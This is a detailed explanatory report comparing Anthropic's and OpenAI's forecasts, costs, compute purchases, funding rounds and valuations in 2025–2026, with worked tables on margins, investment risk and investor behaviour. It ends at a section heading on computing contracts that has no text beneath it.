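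Anthropic's base-case sales forecasts had so far been cautious. In February 2025 the company expected $2.2 billion of revenue for the year, but it raised that forecast to $4.2 billion by summer and about $4.5 billion by December. An investor could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic tended to beat its forecasts.

In January 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reported that Anthropic expected sales of as much as $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027, well above its summer forecasts. But its expenses had grown even faster, and it had pushed back the year in which it expected positive cash flow from 2027 to 2028. In the summer, its best case had been $17 billion of cash in 2028. The new figure was $2.2 billion, according to iTiger's *Claude and ClawdBot Ignite AI Agent Frenzy*.

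The cost of running models had surprised both labs. Anthropic's gross margin for 2025 was 40%, ten percentage points below its earlier goal, because inference on rented Google and Amazon servers cost 23% more than it had expected. OpenAI had aimed for 46% and reached 33%. It told potential investors that unexpectedly high demand had forced it to buy capacity at short notice, when cloud providers charge more. Muppidi found the results notable because the average price of renting computing power had fallen during the year, and both companies kept saying they were learning to run large models more efficiently.

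The revisions weakened both labs' forecasts, but not equally. OpenAI's expected burn through 2030 grew by about $111 billion. Anthropic's best case slipped by one year, to the date its base case had given the previous summer. The forecasts still put Anthropic's spending below OpenAI's, but the ratios that had made Anthropic look so frugal (a third, then 9%) were out of date by the time many investors read about them.

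### Profit with and without training costs

In April 2026 the Journal described a newer set of confidential documents, which the labs had shown investors before closing their funding rounds early that year. According to a summary of the report by Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion in 2028 on computing power for research. Both labs were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on inference, more than half of their revenue. Both presented their profits in two ways, with and without the cost of training models.

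Excluding training costs, OpenAI was on track for a small operating profit before tax in 2026, and Anthropic could also make one in its optimistic scenario. With training costs included, OpenAI would not break even until after 2030, while Anthropic would do so sooner. Which company looked stronger therefore depended on whether training costs were counted.

According to iTiger, Anthropic expected to spend about $12 billion on training and $7 billion on running its models in 2026, with revenue of up to $18 billion. OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training and $14.1 billion on running its models that year, with revenue of $30 billion. The example below subtracts only these two costs from revenue. It leaves out salaries, marketing and everything else, so the results are much better than actual profits would be.

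| Forecast for 2026, in billions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $18.0 | $30.0 |
| Inference | $7.0 | $14.1 |
| Left before training | $11.0 (61% of revenue) | $15.9 (53% of revenue) |
| Training | $12.0 | $32.0 |
| Left after training | –$1.0 (–6%) | –$16.1 (–54%) |

Before training costs, Anthropic and OpenAI each keep more than half of their revenue, and their margins differ by eight percentage points. Training widens the gap to 48 points, so most of Anthropic's expected advantage in 2026 comes from spending less on new models relative to its sales. Anthropic's figures are from its most optimistic forecast, in which inference falls to 39% of revenue from about 60% the year before, so a less optimistic forecast would show a narrower gap. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing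 in 2026. OpenAI's two costs in the table add up to $46 billion, so its figures look realistic.

There is a case for looking at profit before training costs. A lab pays to train a model before selling it, so when a company is growing several times over each year, part of its training bill belongs to the next year's much larger revenue. A rough correction is to subtract 2025 training costs from 2026 revenue instead. That leaves Anthropic with $6.9 billion ($18 billion minus $7 billion minus $4.1 billion) and OpenAI with $6.5 billion ($30 billion minus $14.1 billion minus $9.4 billion). On this view, the losses come from spending on growth, and a lab could stop them by training less. OpenAI's Sarah Friar had said in November that the company could break even if it wanted to.

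But a lab that trained less would soon have an outdated model to sell. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a commentary by AI After Hours, makes this objection and describes each company as a profitable inference business attached to an unprofitable research lab. Customers can easily switch to a competitor's newer model, so training is closer to a running cost than to an optional investment. The Journal also noted that each improvement was costing more than the last and that both labs were releasing models faster. If that continues, each year's training bill will be larger than the last, and the correction above will always be too favorable. The correction works only while revenue grows at least as fast as the cost of the next model.

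Investors can use profit excluding training costs to check whether customers pay more than it costs to serve them, but not to judge which lab uses its capital better, because it leaves out training, the expense on which the two labs differed most.

Anthropic's 2026 results far exceeded its forecasts. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and made its first operating profit in the second quarter. OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion in the first quarter alone, according to PitchBook (2026).

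## The case for spending less, and OpenAI's reply

In an interview with CNBC on 3 January 2026, Daniela Amodei argued that a lab can keep making some of the most capable AI models without matching its rivals' budgets. She said Anthropic had worked with "a fraction" of their compute and capital and had still had the best models for most of the past few years. In February her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued that a lab that orders too much compute too early can go bankrupt, even if AI turns out to be as valuable as it hopes. This reason for restraint would hold even if Anthropic were no more efficient than other labs. OpenAI's executives thought a lab was more likely to suffer from having too little compute than too much.

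### "Do more with less"

Daniela Amodei named several ways to save. A model can learn more from the same amount of computing if the lab improves its training data or its post-training, the stage in which the lab refines a model that has already learned from its main body of text. Products that are cheaper to run let the same chips serve more customers. A lab that buys from several cloud companies can take capacity wherever it is available or cheap.

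OpenAI was doing some of this too. Two weeks later, Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI had gone from one compute supplier to many within three years. It trained its models on premium hardware and used cheaper machines for high-volume work. These methods probably save money, but they explain a gap between the two labs only if Anthropic was better at them.

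Amodei conceded that Anthropic's need for compute would keep rising. She also said that the figures quoted for the labs' computing deals were not directly comparable, which is fair, since some of the deals weren't binding. But if the figures aren't comparable, they also can't show that Anthropic was operating with a fraction of its rivals' compute.

The amounts the labs had raised are a better test. The New York Times put Anthropic's total at at least $40 billion and OpenAI's at over $60 billion, which means Anthropic had raised about two thirds as much. With the lower total from December, the ratio is a little under half. Neither ratio suggests that a small lab was keeping up with a far richer one.

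The gap in compute was narrower still. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reported on a memo that OpenAI sent its investors in April 2026. OpenAI measured computing capacity by the electric power it draws, and estimated its own at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, and OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate its rival's figure.

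"A fraction" describes the labs' plans better than what they had at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* says Anthropic reportedly intended to invest in at least 10 gigawatts over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30 in 2025 alone. But Dario Amodei made a more modest claim than his sister, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" and buying an amount comparable to the biggest of them.

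He also argued that a lab with somewhat less compute might keep up without being unusually efficient, because the returns from training compute are "log-linear", meaning that each doubling brings roughly the same improvement however much a lab already has. Going from 1.4 to 1.9 gigawatts would therefore bring less than half the improvement of one doubling, and slightly better data might make up for that.

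The claim to have had the best models is harder to check, because "best" depends on the task. Dario Amodei told Patel that Claude and OpenAI's GPT models were good at different things, and even at different types of coding. Anthropic had a strong position with programmers. By the spring of 2026, companies such as Uber and Netflix were increasingly using its programming tool, Claude Code, and some customers preferred it to competitors such as Cursor, according to *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But leading in one valuable market is a smaller achievement than having the best models overall for most of several years.

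Any lead was also easy to lose. Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, thought Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several versions of its Opus model and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. By then Anthropic had far more money than it had in January. That quarter falls outside the period Daniela Amodei was talking about, so it does not refute her claim, but the claim is still Anthropic's opinion of its own products.

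### How a lab could be right about AI and still go bankrupt

At the beginning of 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much compute it would want at the end of 2027. Dario Amodei warned about a lab that orders $1 trillion of compute a year because it expects its revenue to grow tenfold two years in a row. He assumed five-year contracts, which would bring the total to $5 trillion. The table shows how much of the yearly bill revenue would cover if growth were slower or later than expected.

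| | Tenfold growth | Fivefold growth | Tenfold growth, one year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the start of 2026 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| End of 2026 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| End of 2027 | $1 trillion | $250 billion | $100 billion |
| Share of the compute bill covered | 100% | 25% | 10% |

Fivefold growth two years running would be extraordinary for any company, but here revenue would still cover only a quarter of the compute bill. If revenue kept growing fivefold, it would pass $1 trillion a year about ten months later. Even if it rose smoothly, the lab would fall roughly $400 billion short on compute alone during those ten months. OpenAI's funding round in early 2026, the biggest private fundraising of all time, raised $122 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). No lab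 could count on investors to cover a gap more than three times that size.

Amodei was much surer about the technology than about the revenue. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could exist within one or two years. The trillions in revenue might take another year or two to follow, or conceivably five. Even if an AI could find cures for diseases, drug makers would still have to manufacture them and regulators would have to approve them.

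Patel thought the two beliefs were hard to combine. If such systems were one to three years away, a lab should want as much compute as it could get. It might put the "geniuses" to work on AI research without waiting for outside customers. A lab that bought $300 billion of compute a year would also lose ground to a competitor that bought $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that the larger purchase would bring some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt before it could benefit.

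His example shows that some level of buying is ruinous, but no lab was close to it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta as much as $135 billion. One trillion dollars a year is nearly twice their combined total. OpenAI's commitments of up to $1.4 trillion covered eight years, an average of up to $175 billion a year.

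OpenAI could still get into trouble with a bill of that size. Its annualised revenue was just over $20 billion and had been growing about threefold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $180 billion, barely enough to cover an average year of the commitments. OpenAI forecast only $60 billion for 2027. The payments would probably start below average and rise later, which would help, but the company needed growth to continue for several years.

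Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "YOLOing", or betting recklessly, and said he had the impression that some had "not written down the spreadsheet". He offered no evidence. He said that behaving responsibly meant calculating the risk and did not refer to the absolute amount spent. Anthropic had bought enough computing power to serve strong growth but not a full tenfold increase each year, and accepted that it might not meet all demand. He also thought it was better protected than its rivals if growth disappointed, because it had better margins and its business customers were less fickle than consumers.

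### Why a profit may mean that a lab bought too little

Patel also asked why Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028, when more compute might be especially useful. Amodei answered that labs make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. He gave a simplified example of a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half the compute for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so it makes a $50 billion profit. The lab decides how much compute to buy in advance, but customer demand determines how much of it goes to serving customers.

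The table below extends his example to higher and lower demand, keeping revenue at $3 per dollar of inference. It leaves out salaries and other costs.

| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | –$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

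The lab that bought too little compute to meet its demand makes the most profit and does the least research. Patel suggested that Anthropic must therefore be planning to underinvest. Amodei denied this, saying that demand was hard to predict.

If he is right about the industry, a profit is poor evidence that a lab uses its capital well. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when it was short of compute.

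### OpenAI's case for buying ahead

OpenAI had made the opposite argument before Dario Amodei gave this interview. In November 2025 Sam Altman defended the company's $1.4 trillion of commitments in a post on X. He wrote that the risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely" than the risk of having too much. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was already holding back new features and models because it lacked capacity. Altman noted that big infrastructure projects take years, so a lab that waits until demand is certain will be short of computing power for years.

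A shortage in 2025 was good evidence of demand that year, but the contracts were a bet on demand up to 2033. Altman expected OpenAI's revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and an AFP story in Malay Mail (2025) reported that this growth would come from robotics, scientific discovery and consumer devices that OpenAI had not yet released.

Friar gave the argument some numbers in January. Each year since 2023, OpenAI's revenue had grown almost exactly in line with its computing capacity.

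| | OpenAI's capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar concluded that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute. But the same pattern would appear if revenue were driving compute, because a lab with more customers has more money to buy chips and more reason to buy them.

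Anthropic's figures do not fit the pattern. At the end of 2025 it had run-rate revenue of $9 billion and, by OpenAI's estimate, 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $6.4 billion per gigawatt. By this measure OpenAI was the more efficient lab. By early April Anthropic's run rate had passed $30 billion. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, put Anthropic's capacity at about 2 gigawatts at the beginning of the year. If it still had about that much, its run rate was around $15 billion per gigawatt, well above OpenAI's figure for 2025. So revenue can grow faster than compute for a while, at least in a lab that starts with spare capacity. Part of the difference comes from accounting, since Anthropic records the full price of sales made through cloud partners.

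Friar also presented OpenAI's losses as a choice, saying the company could break even if it wanted to. She cited gross margins that she called "very healthy", TipRanks reported, but the margin for 2025 turned out well below target. The company burned $8 billion in cash that year and had expected to spend $9.4 billion on training, so it might just have avoided burning cash if it had trained nothing. But its operating loss was about $21 billion, and without the training costs it would still have lost more than $11 billion. Patel guessed that a lab that stopped training would stay profitable for only about two months.

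In her January post, Friar described OpenAI's buying as more careful than Dario Amodei's remarks about spreadsheets implied. She said the company rented from partners, kept its contracts flexible and committed money in stages as demand appeared, "without locking in more of the future than the market has earned". She may have been less confident in private. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* summarises a report by The Information that Friar warned slowing revenue growth might not support Altman's $600 billion plan for servers. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that she and Altman issued a joint statement on 27 April calling reports of friction over compute spending "ridiculous".

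OpenAI attacked Anthropic's caution in an April memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later, while OpenAI itself was planning for 30 by 2030. It wrote that Anthropic was on "a meaningfully smaller curve" and that compute had become "a product constraint". It also accused Anthropic of passing the costs of "short-sightedness on compute" to customers. OpenAI was right about the shortage, but it also had other reasons to make this case that week. Anthropic had just announced the $30 billion run rate and a more powerful model, Mythos, and was considering an IPO, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

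### What the shortage cost Anthropic

In late March, Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026). *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that by early April Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, and paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Kim, who sided with OpenAI in the dispute, found that Claude often went down.

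Dario Amodei acknowledged the problem at Anthropic's developer conference on 6 May. He said Anthropic had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth in a year, but revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. "And so that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," he said (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*).

An annualised rate of 80-fold means that revenue roughly tripled in three months, since four triplings make 81. Tenfold annual growth would have taken Anthropic's revenue from $9 billion to about $16 billion by the end of March. At the rate Amodei described, it reached about $27 billion. In February he had called buying for tenfold growth too dangerous, but even a lab that had done so would have been short of computing capacity that spring. The shortage is therefore weak evidence against his argument about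 bankruptcy. It does show that even a careful forecast can be far off, and in 2026 the error was to underestimate demand, as Altman had said was more likely.

The limits probably drove some customers away, but how many is unclear. Some users announced on social media that they were cancelling their subscriptions because Claude Code had got worse. Part of the cause was three software bugs from early March, which Anthropic's internal tests had missed and more compute would not have fixed. Anthropic at first told users that it could not reproduce the problems. In early April, OpenAI announced that weekly users of Codex, its own coding tool, had risen from two million to three million in under a month. Some of the new users may have come from Claude, though demand for such tools was rising everywhere. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 1,300% in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's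 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), so any sales it lost would have added to that growth.

Anthropic's limits on customers also reflected, at least in part, a decision to prioritize research. In those six months it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running models for customers. In Amodei's simplified example, unexpected demand takes compute away from research, but Anthropic put about four fifths of this spending into research while customers faced limits. Spending is only a rough guide to how the chips were divided, and cutting research might have hurt Anthropic more later.

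Besides rationing, a lab that runs short of computing capacity can buy more elsewhere, though it may be scarcer and more expensive, as PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes noted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's AI company, even though Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". The deal gave it 300 megawatts within the month, equal to about a fifth of its estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic then doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on its paid plans and stopped reducing them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers.

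One analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the deal could bring Musk's company $3 billion to $4 billion a year. That works out at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, within the $10 billion to $15 billion that Amodei had given in February as the industry's normal annual cost. If the analyst was right, Anthropic didn't pay much extra for buying late. But it was lucky that a competitor had a finished data centre to spare. Labs can't plan on that, and most new capacity takes a year or more to build.

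By buying too little computing power, Anthropic lost some customers and a good deal of goodwill and became somewhat dependent on a rival, but it recovered within months. A lab that bought far too much might not recover at all, which supports Dario Amodei's view that overbuying is the worse mistake. But his argument was about extreme amounts, and nothing that happened in the spring suggests that Anthropic would have been in danger if it had ordered, say, 50% more.

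Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it agreed. In April it signed deals for up to 10 gigawatts, and 22V Research expected by September that it would have over 30 by the end of the decade, as much as OpenAI had said it was planning. Those contracts exposed it to the risk that Amodei had described. Its October prospectus showed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Kahn reported that many of the business customers Amodei had called less fickle could cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic was trying to move them to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, but at the end of June customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future revenue, just over 2% of what it had promised its cloud suppliers.

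## What investors were expected to do, and the private funding of early 2026

CNBC's article on Daniela Amodei's January interview also predicted that Anthropic would gain if investors began to demand efficiency, and that OpenAI's approach would remain the standard if markets kept funding scale. Within five months both labs had raised enormous sums privately, which provided some early evidence about the prediction.

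The prediction that investors would demand efficiency must first be made more specific, because it doesn't say what that demand would look like. If investors wanted efficiency, they would pay more for a lab that burns less cash, other things being equal, and would name costs or margins among their reasons. OpenAI would have trouble raising money, or would have to cut its plans to get it. If investors were paying for scale, OpenAI would get the money it asked for at a rising valuation, and its computing capacity would help it do so.

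In a third case, which CNBC did not include, investors could prefer Anthropic because its sales were growing faster, regardless of how much it spent. Its valuation would then follow news about revenue, and it could buy as much compute as OpenAI without deterring investors.

### The February and March rounds

On 12 February Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation (one that includes the new cash) of $380 billion, about twice the figure from September. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the American investment firm Coatue led the round. Anthropic (2026) said the money would pay for research, products and infrastructure. It put run-rate revenue at $14 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of December, and said more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years before.

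The lead investors talked about customers too. Philippe Laffont, Coatue's founder, cited Anthropic's focus on coding and business systems and its ability to "rapidly scale its offerings". Choo Yong Cheen, who oversees private equity at GIC, called it the clear leader in AI for businesses. GIC's own announcement (GIC, 2026) also praised the company's leadership and technical depth, but none of these statements mentioned low spending. They may not give the firms' full reasoning, since a company picks the quotations for its press release and investors rarely criticise what they have just bought. Still, if Anthropic had considered low spending its best selling point, the press release was an obvious place to say so.

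Some of the money was tied to future spending. According to *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI* (O'Brien, 2026), the round included part of the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November, in a deal that would eventually commit Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

OpenAI was raising money at the same time. In January it was reportedly seeking $100 billion at a valuation of $830 billion (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion on 27 February, made up of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) put the post-money valuation at $852 billion and the total raised at $122 billion, including more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through banks.

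OpenAI raised more than it had asked for, at roughly the valuation it wanted. The round valued it at $730 billion before the new money, which matches the January figures if the $830 billion included the $100 billion. OpenAI did not play down its spending. In the March announcement it called compute a "strategic advantage", and it had recently raised its forecasts of cash burn sharply. This strongly suggests that investors were still paying for scale.

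The market was unusual, though, because three companies supplied 90% of the money in OpenAI's round. Two of them, Nvidia and Amazon, sell OpenAI the chips and cloud capacity that it would spend the money on, so they have a reason to finance it that a pension fund does not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) also reported that $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The other $87 billion was not subject to that condition and was still nearly three times what Anthropic had raised in February.

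During the fundraising, Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026) reported a target well under half of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in commitments. The lower figure may have been a concession to investors who worried about the company's spending. It could also reflect much the same plan, because the target ran only through 2030, while the commitments ran to 2033 and the payments would probably be largest in the later years.

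### Demand shifts towards Anthropic

Employees and early backers of a private company can sometimes sell their shares to other investors on the secondary market. Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that at least $600 million of OpenAI stock had no buyers in April. The founder of Next Round Capital, a platform that arranges such sales, said investors were willing to spend $2 billion on Anthropic shares.

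On Forge Global, another marketplace, prices implied a value of about $1 trillion for Anthropic and $880 billion for OpenAI, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic nears $1 trillion valuation as secondary market demand surges* (2026). The article describes OpenAI's stock as trading below its latest funding valuation, but $880 billion is slightly above that valuation of $852 billion. On these prices, buyers still wanted OpenAI's stock but would not pay much more than the March investors had, while they were paying more than two and a half times Anthropic's February price.

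OpenAI's own backers gave some reasons to the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times carried. One early backer asked why a company with a billion ChatGPT users was chasing business customers and programmers, and called it "deeply unfocused". Another, who had invested in both labs, said the March round made sense only if an IPO valued OpenAI at $1.2 trillion or more, which was hard to justify when Anthropic shares were available at a $380 billion valuation. A low price is a reason to buy shares in any company, whether or not it uses capital efficiently.

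Sarah Friar replied that the round had been oversubscribed and that talk of unsupportive investors "defies the facts". Still, OpenAI was changing course in ways that saved money. It dropped plans for a $30 billion data centre in Britain and for an extension of its site in Abilene, Texas, and it was moving compute from consumer products to Codex, its coding tool, because business customers brought higher margins. Investor pressure for efficiency could explain these changes, but so could the loss of business customers to a competitor. OpenAI still wanted 30 gigawatts by 2030, however, and planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year.

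Anthropic continued to describe itself as careful. In April, the same month the company signed deals for up to 10 gigawatts, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, promised a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure."

### The May round

On 28 May Anthropic announced that it had raised a further $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The American investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round. Anthropic (2026) said large cloud companies had committed $15 billion of the total earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon. The other $50 billion came from other investors. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested. Anthropic planned to spend the money on safety research, more compute, and its products and partnerships.

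| | Anthropic, February | OpenAI, March | Anthropic, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $30 billion | $122 billion | $65 billion |
| Valuation before the new money | $350 billion | $730 billion | $900 billion |
| Valuation including it | $380 billion | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Run-rate revenue | $14 billion | $24 billion | $47 billion |
| Valuation (including new money) ÷ run-rate revenue | 27 | 36 | 21 |

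OpenAI's run rate here is twelve times the $2 billion a month it reported in March. Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's by 13% including the new money each had raised, or by 23% excluding it, as The Philadelphia Inquirer did. The first gap is smaller because OpenAI had raised nearly twice as much.

As the last row shows, investors paid much less for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's. Different accounting explains some of the gap. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in April that Anthropic was overstating its run rate, then $30 billion, by about $8 billion because it counted its cloud partners' share of sales. If she is right and the May run rate was overstated in the same proportion, Anthropic's multiple rises from 21 to about 28, still below OpenAI's 36. Investors also tend to pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger,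 since it has less room to grow. The multiples therefore don't prove that investors ignored efficiency, but they give no sign of a premium for it.

The lead investors again cited customers and technology as reasons for investing. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter pointed to large-scale adoption by demanding organisations, and Alfred Lin of Sequoia to companies that gave Claude complex work. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks praised the company's culture, mission and commercial momentum, and Marc Stad of Dragoneer was struck by the pace of technical progress. Anthropic's announcement also presented its new computing agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX as good news, much as OpenAI had done with its suppliers in March.

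### The confidential filing of 1 June

Four days later Anthropic submitted its draft S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced this in two short paragraphs and said the offering would depend on market conditions. It cited Rule 135, which lets companies announce a planned offering if they give very few details.

The accounts, the list of risks and the terms of the computing contracts all stayed secret. In *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, Garfinkle (2026) wrote, "We have no real numbers yet," and thought the company might list in the summer, in the autumn or never. In *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, Fiegerman (2026) reported only that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were likely to be considered for leading roles in the offering.

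Anthropic's decision to file before OpenAI surprised people. According to O'Brien (2026), in *Top analyst sees ‘opening of the floodgates for the IPO market’*, Patrick Corrigan, a law professor at Notre Dame who studies IPOs, had expected OpenAI to go first and saw some advantage for whichever company did. Kopack (2026), in *Anthropic files for IPO before OpenAI amid race to the public markets*, cited the taxi apps Lyft and Uber as a precedent. Lyft listed first in 2019, and its shares did better afterward. This is only one pair of companies, so the evidence is weak. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, the order hardly mattered, because Wall Street knew both companies well and would probably be able to read OpenAI's prospectus before Anthropic set its price.

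In *An Eye on OpenAI*, PitchBook's Rolfes (2026) thought it would matter a good deal if Anthropic listed first and reported a profitable quarter, because OpenAI would then have to sell its shares against a profitable competitor with a higher valuation. This is close to CNBC's first case, but it was a forecast of how public investors would behave rather than a report of what private investors had done.

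Most commentators attributed Anthropic's lead to sales. Axios credited its early focus on business customers, and Fiegerman cited advances in coding and cybersecurity that had attracted them. Rolfes estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on large language models in the first quarter, up from 24% about 18 months earlier, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%. Those estimates rest partly on figures from Menlo Ventures, which had invested in Anthropic. Axios added that a focus on businesses could become a weakness, because some companies were already questioning their AI bills and looking for cheaper models.

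Rolfes also made capital efficiency, measured as run-rate revenue per dollar of capital raised, a fifth of the score that PitchBook gives AI companies. In the same data, Anthropic went from being less efficient than OpenAI in January to more efficient in June. In January Anthropic had raised $4 to $5 for each dollar of run-rate revenue, and OpenAI about $3. By June Anthropic had raised $126.8 billion, or about $2.70 per dollar of run-rate revenue, and OpenAI had raised $185.9 billion, or between $5.60 and $7.40, depending on the estimate of its revenue.

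But Anthropic still raised a lot of capital. Its total roughly tripled in that time, and the ratio improved because run-rate revenue grew about fivefold. The February and May rounds came to $95 billion, more than twice the roughly $40 billion Anthropic had raised up to January, and more than three quarters of what OpenAI raised in its record round. Partners had promised some of this money earlier. Even so, Anthropic was asking a lot of investors by raising this much in under four months and then filing for an IPO.

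### Thrift or growth?

While Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money, seven investors at six firms publicly explained why they had backed Anthropic. Their case was about growth. They cited business adoption, coding, technology and the company's leadership, and none mentioned its costs, margins or cash burn. Investors may have discussed finances privately, and Garfinkle reported that OpenAI's weaker finances came up in talk about which lab investors would prefer.

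The timing mostly supports the same conclusion. Forecasts that put Anthropic's cash burn below OpenAI's had been public since November, and Daniela Amodei had made the argument for efficiency on television in January, but OpenAI still filled its round in March. The strong preference for Anthropic's shares appeared in April, by which time its run rate had more than doubled since February. Anthropic was then committing to far more compute than before, so demand should have weakened if investors had been attracted by thrift. Between the February and May rounds, the valuation rose about 2.5-fold and run-rate revenue about 3.4-fold, so revenue growth is enough to account for the whole increase in valuation.

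PitchBook's figures for four AI companies with revenue allow a rougher check. Databricks sells data software, and xAI is the lab Elon Musk merged into SpaceX.

| | Run-rate revenue per dollar of capital raised | Valuation ÷ run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 37 cents | 20.5 |
| Databricks | 18 cents | 24.8 |
| OpenAI | 16 cents | 26 to 34 |
| xAI | 7 cents | 78 |

Investors paid more per dollar of revenue for companies that had less revenue relative to their capital. Revenue is the numerator in one column and the denominator in the other, so a company with high revenue will tend to look both efficient and cheap, even if investors don't favor waste. The figure for xAI also came from a merger between two of Musk's own companies. Still, if investors paid a large premium for efficiency, the two rankings would probably not be exact opposites.

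The best evidence for thrift comes from May, when Anthropic, while negotiating the round, showed investors a forecast of its first quarterly operating profit, $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. Compute would take 56 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, down from 71 cents in the first, according to Quartz (2026).

Investors could have been equally pleased about growth, because growth produced the improvement. First-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, so the forecast implies that spending on compute would rise by almost 80% in three months, from about $3.4 billion to $6.1 billion. Compute spending fell as a share of revenue only because revenue was set to rise by 127%. Investors would have wanted to buy whether they looked at the 56 cents of compute spending per dollar of revenue or the $10.9 billion in revenue, so we can't infer from the price they paid which figure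 they were looking at.

Anthropic's own account also links the two explanations, growth and cost control. According to Chang and Hsiao, Daniela Amodei argued in January that businesses pay for predictable value and find it hard to switch suppliers, because an AI system becomes part of their procurement, training and daily work. On this view, a lab that sells to businesses grows while avoiding spending on customers who bring in no revenue. Anthropic's record in 2026 can't separate the two explanations, because the company neither grew fast while its costs got out of hand nor cut its costs while sales stood still.

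Investors also did not have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia, three of the four firms that led Anthropic's May round, had invested in OpenAI in March, as had Coatue, which co-led Anthropic's February round. Firms that expect several labs to do well can invest in all of them. Their money is then a bet on AI in general and is weak evidence of which way of running a lab they prefer.

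The summer's results did not settle the matter, because Anthropic again reported good news on sales and costs together. In August it told prospective investors that second-quarter revenue had exceeded $11.5 billion, above the May forecast, and that adjusted operating income was positive, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and reported by Fortune (2026). In early September, demand for Anthropic's shares on the secondary market was still far above demand for OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026).

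## Anthropic's computing contracts, from about $100 billion to about $800 billion

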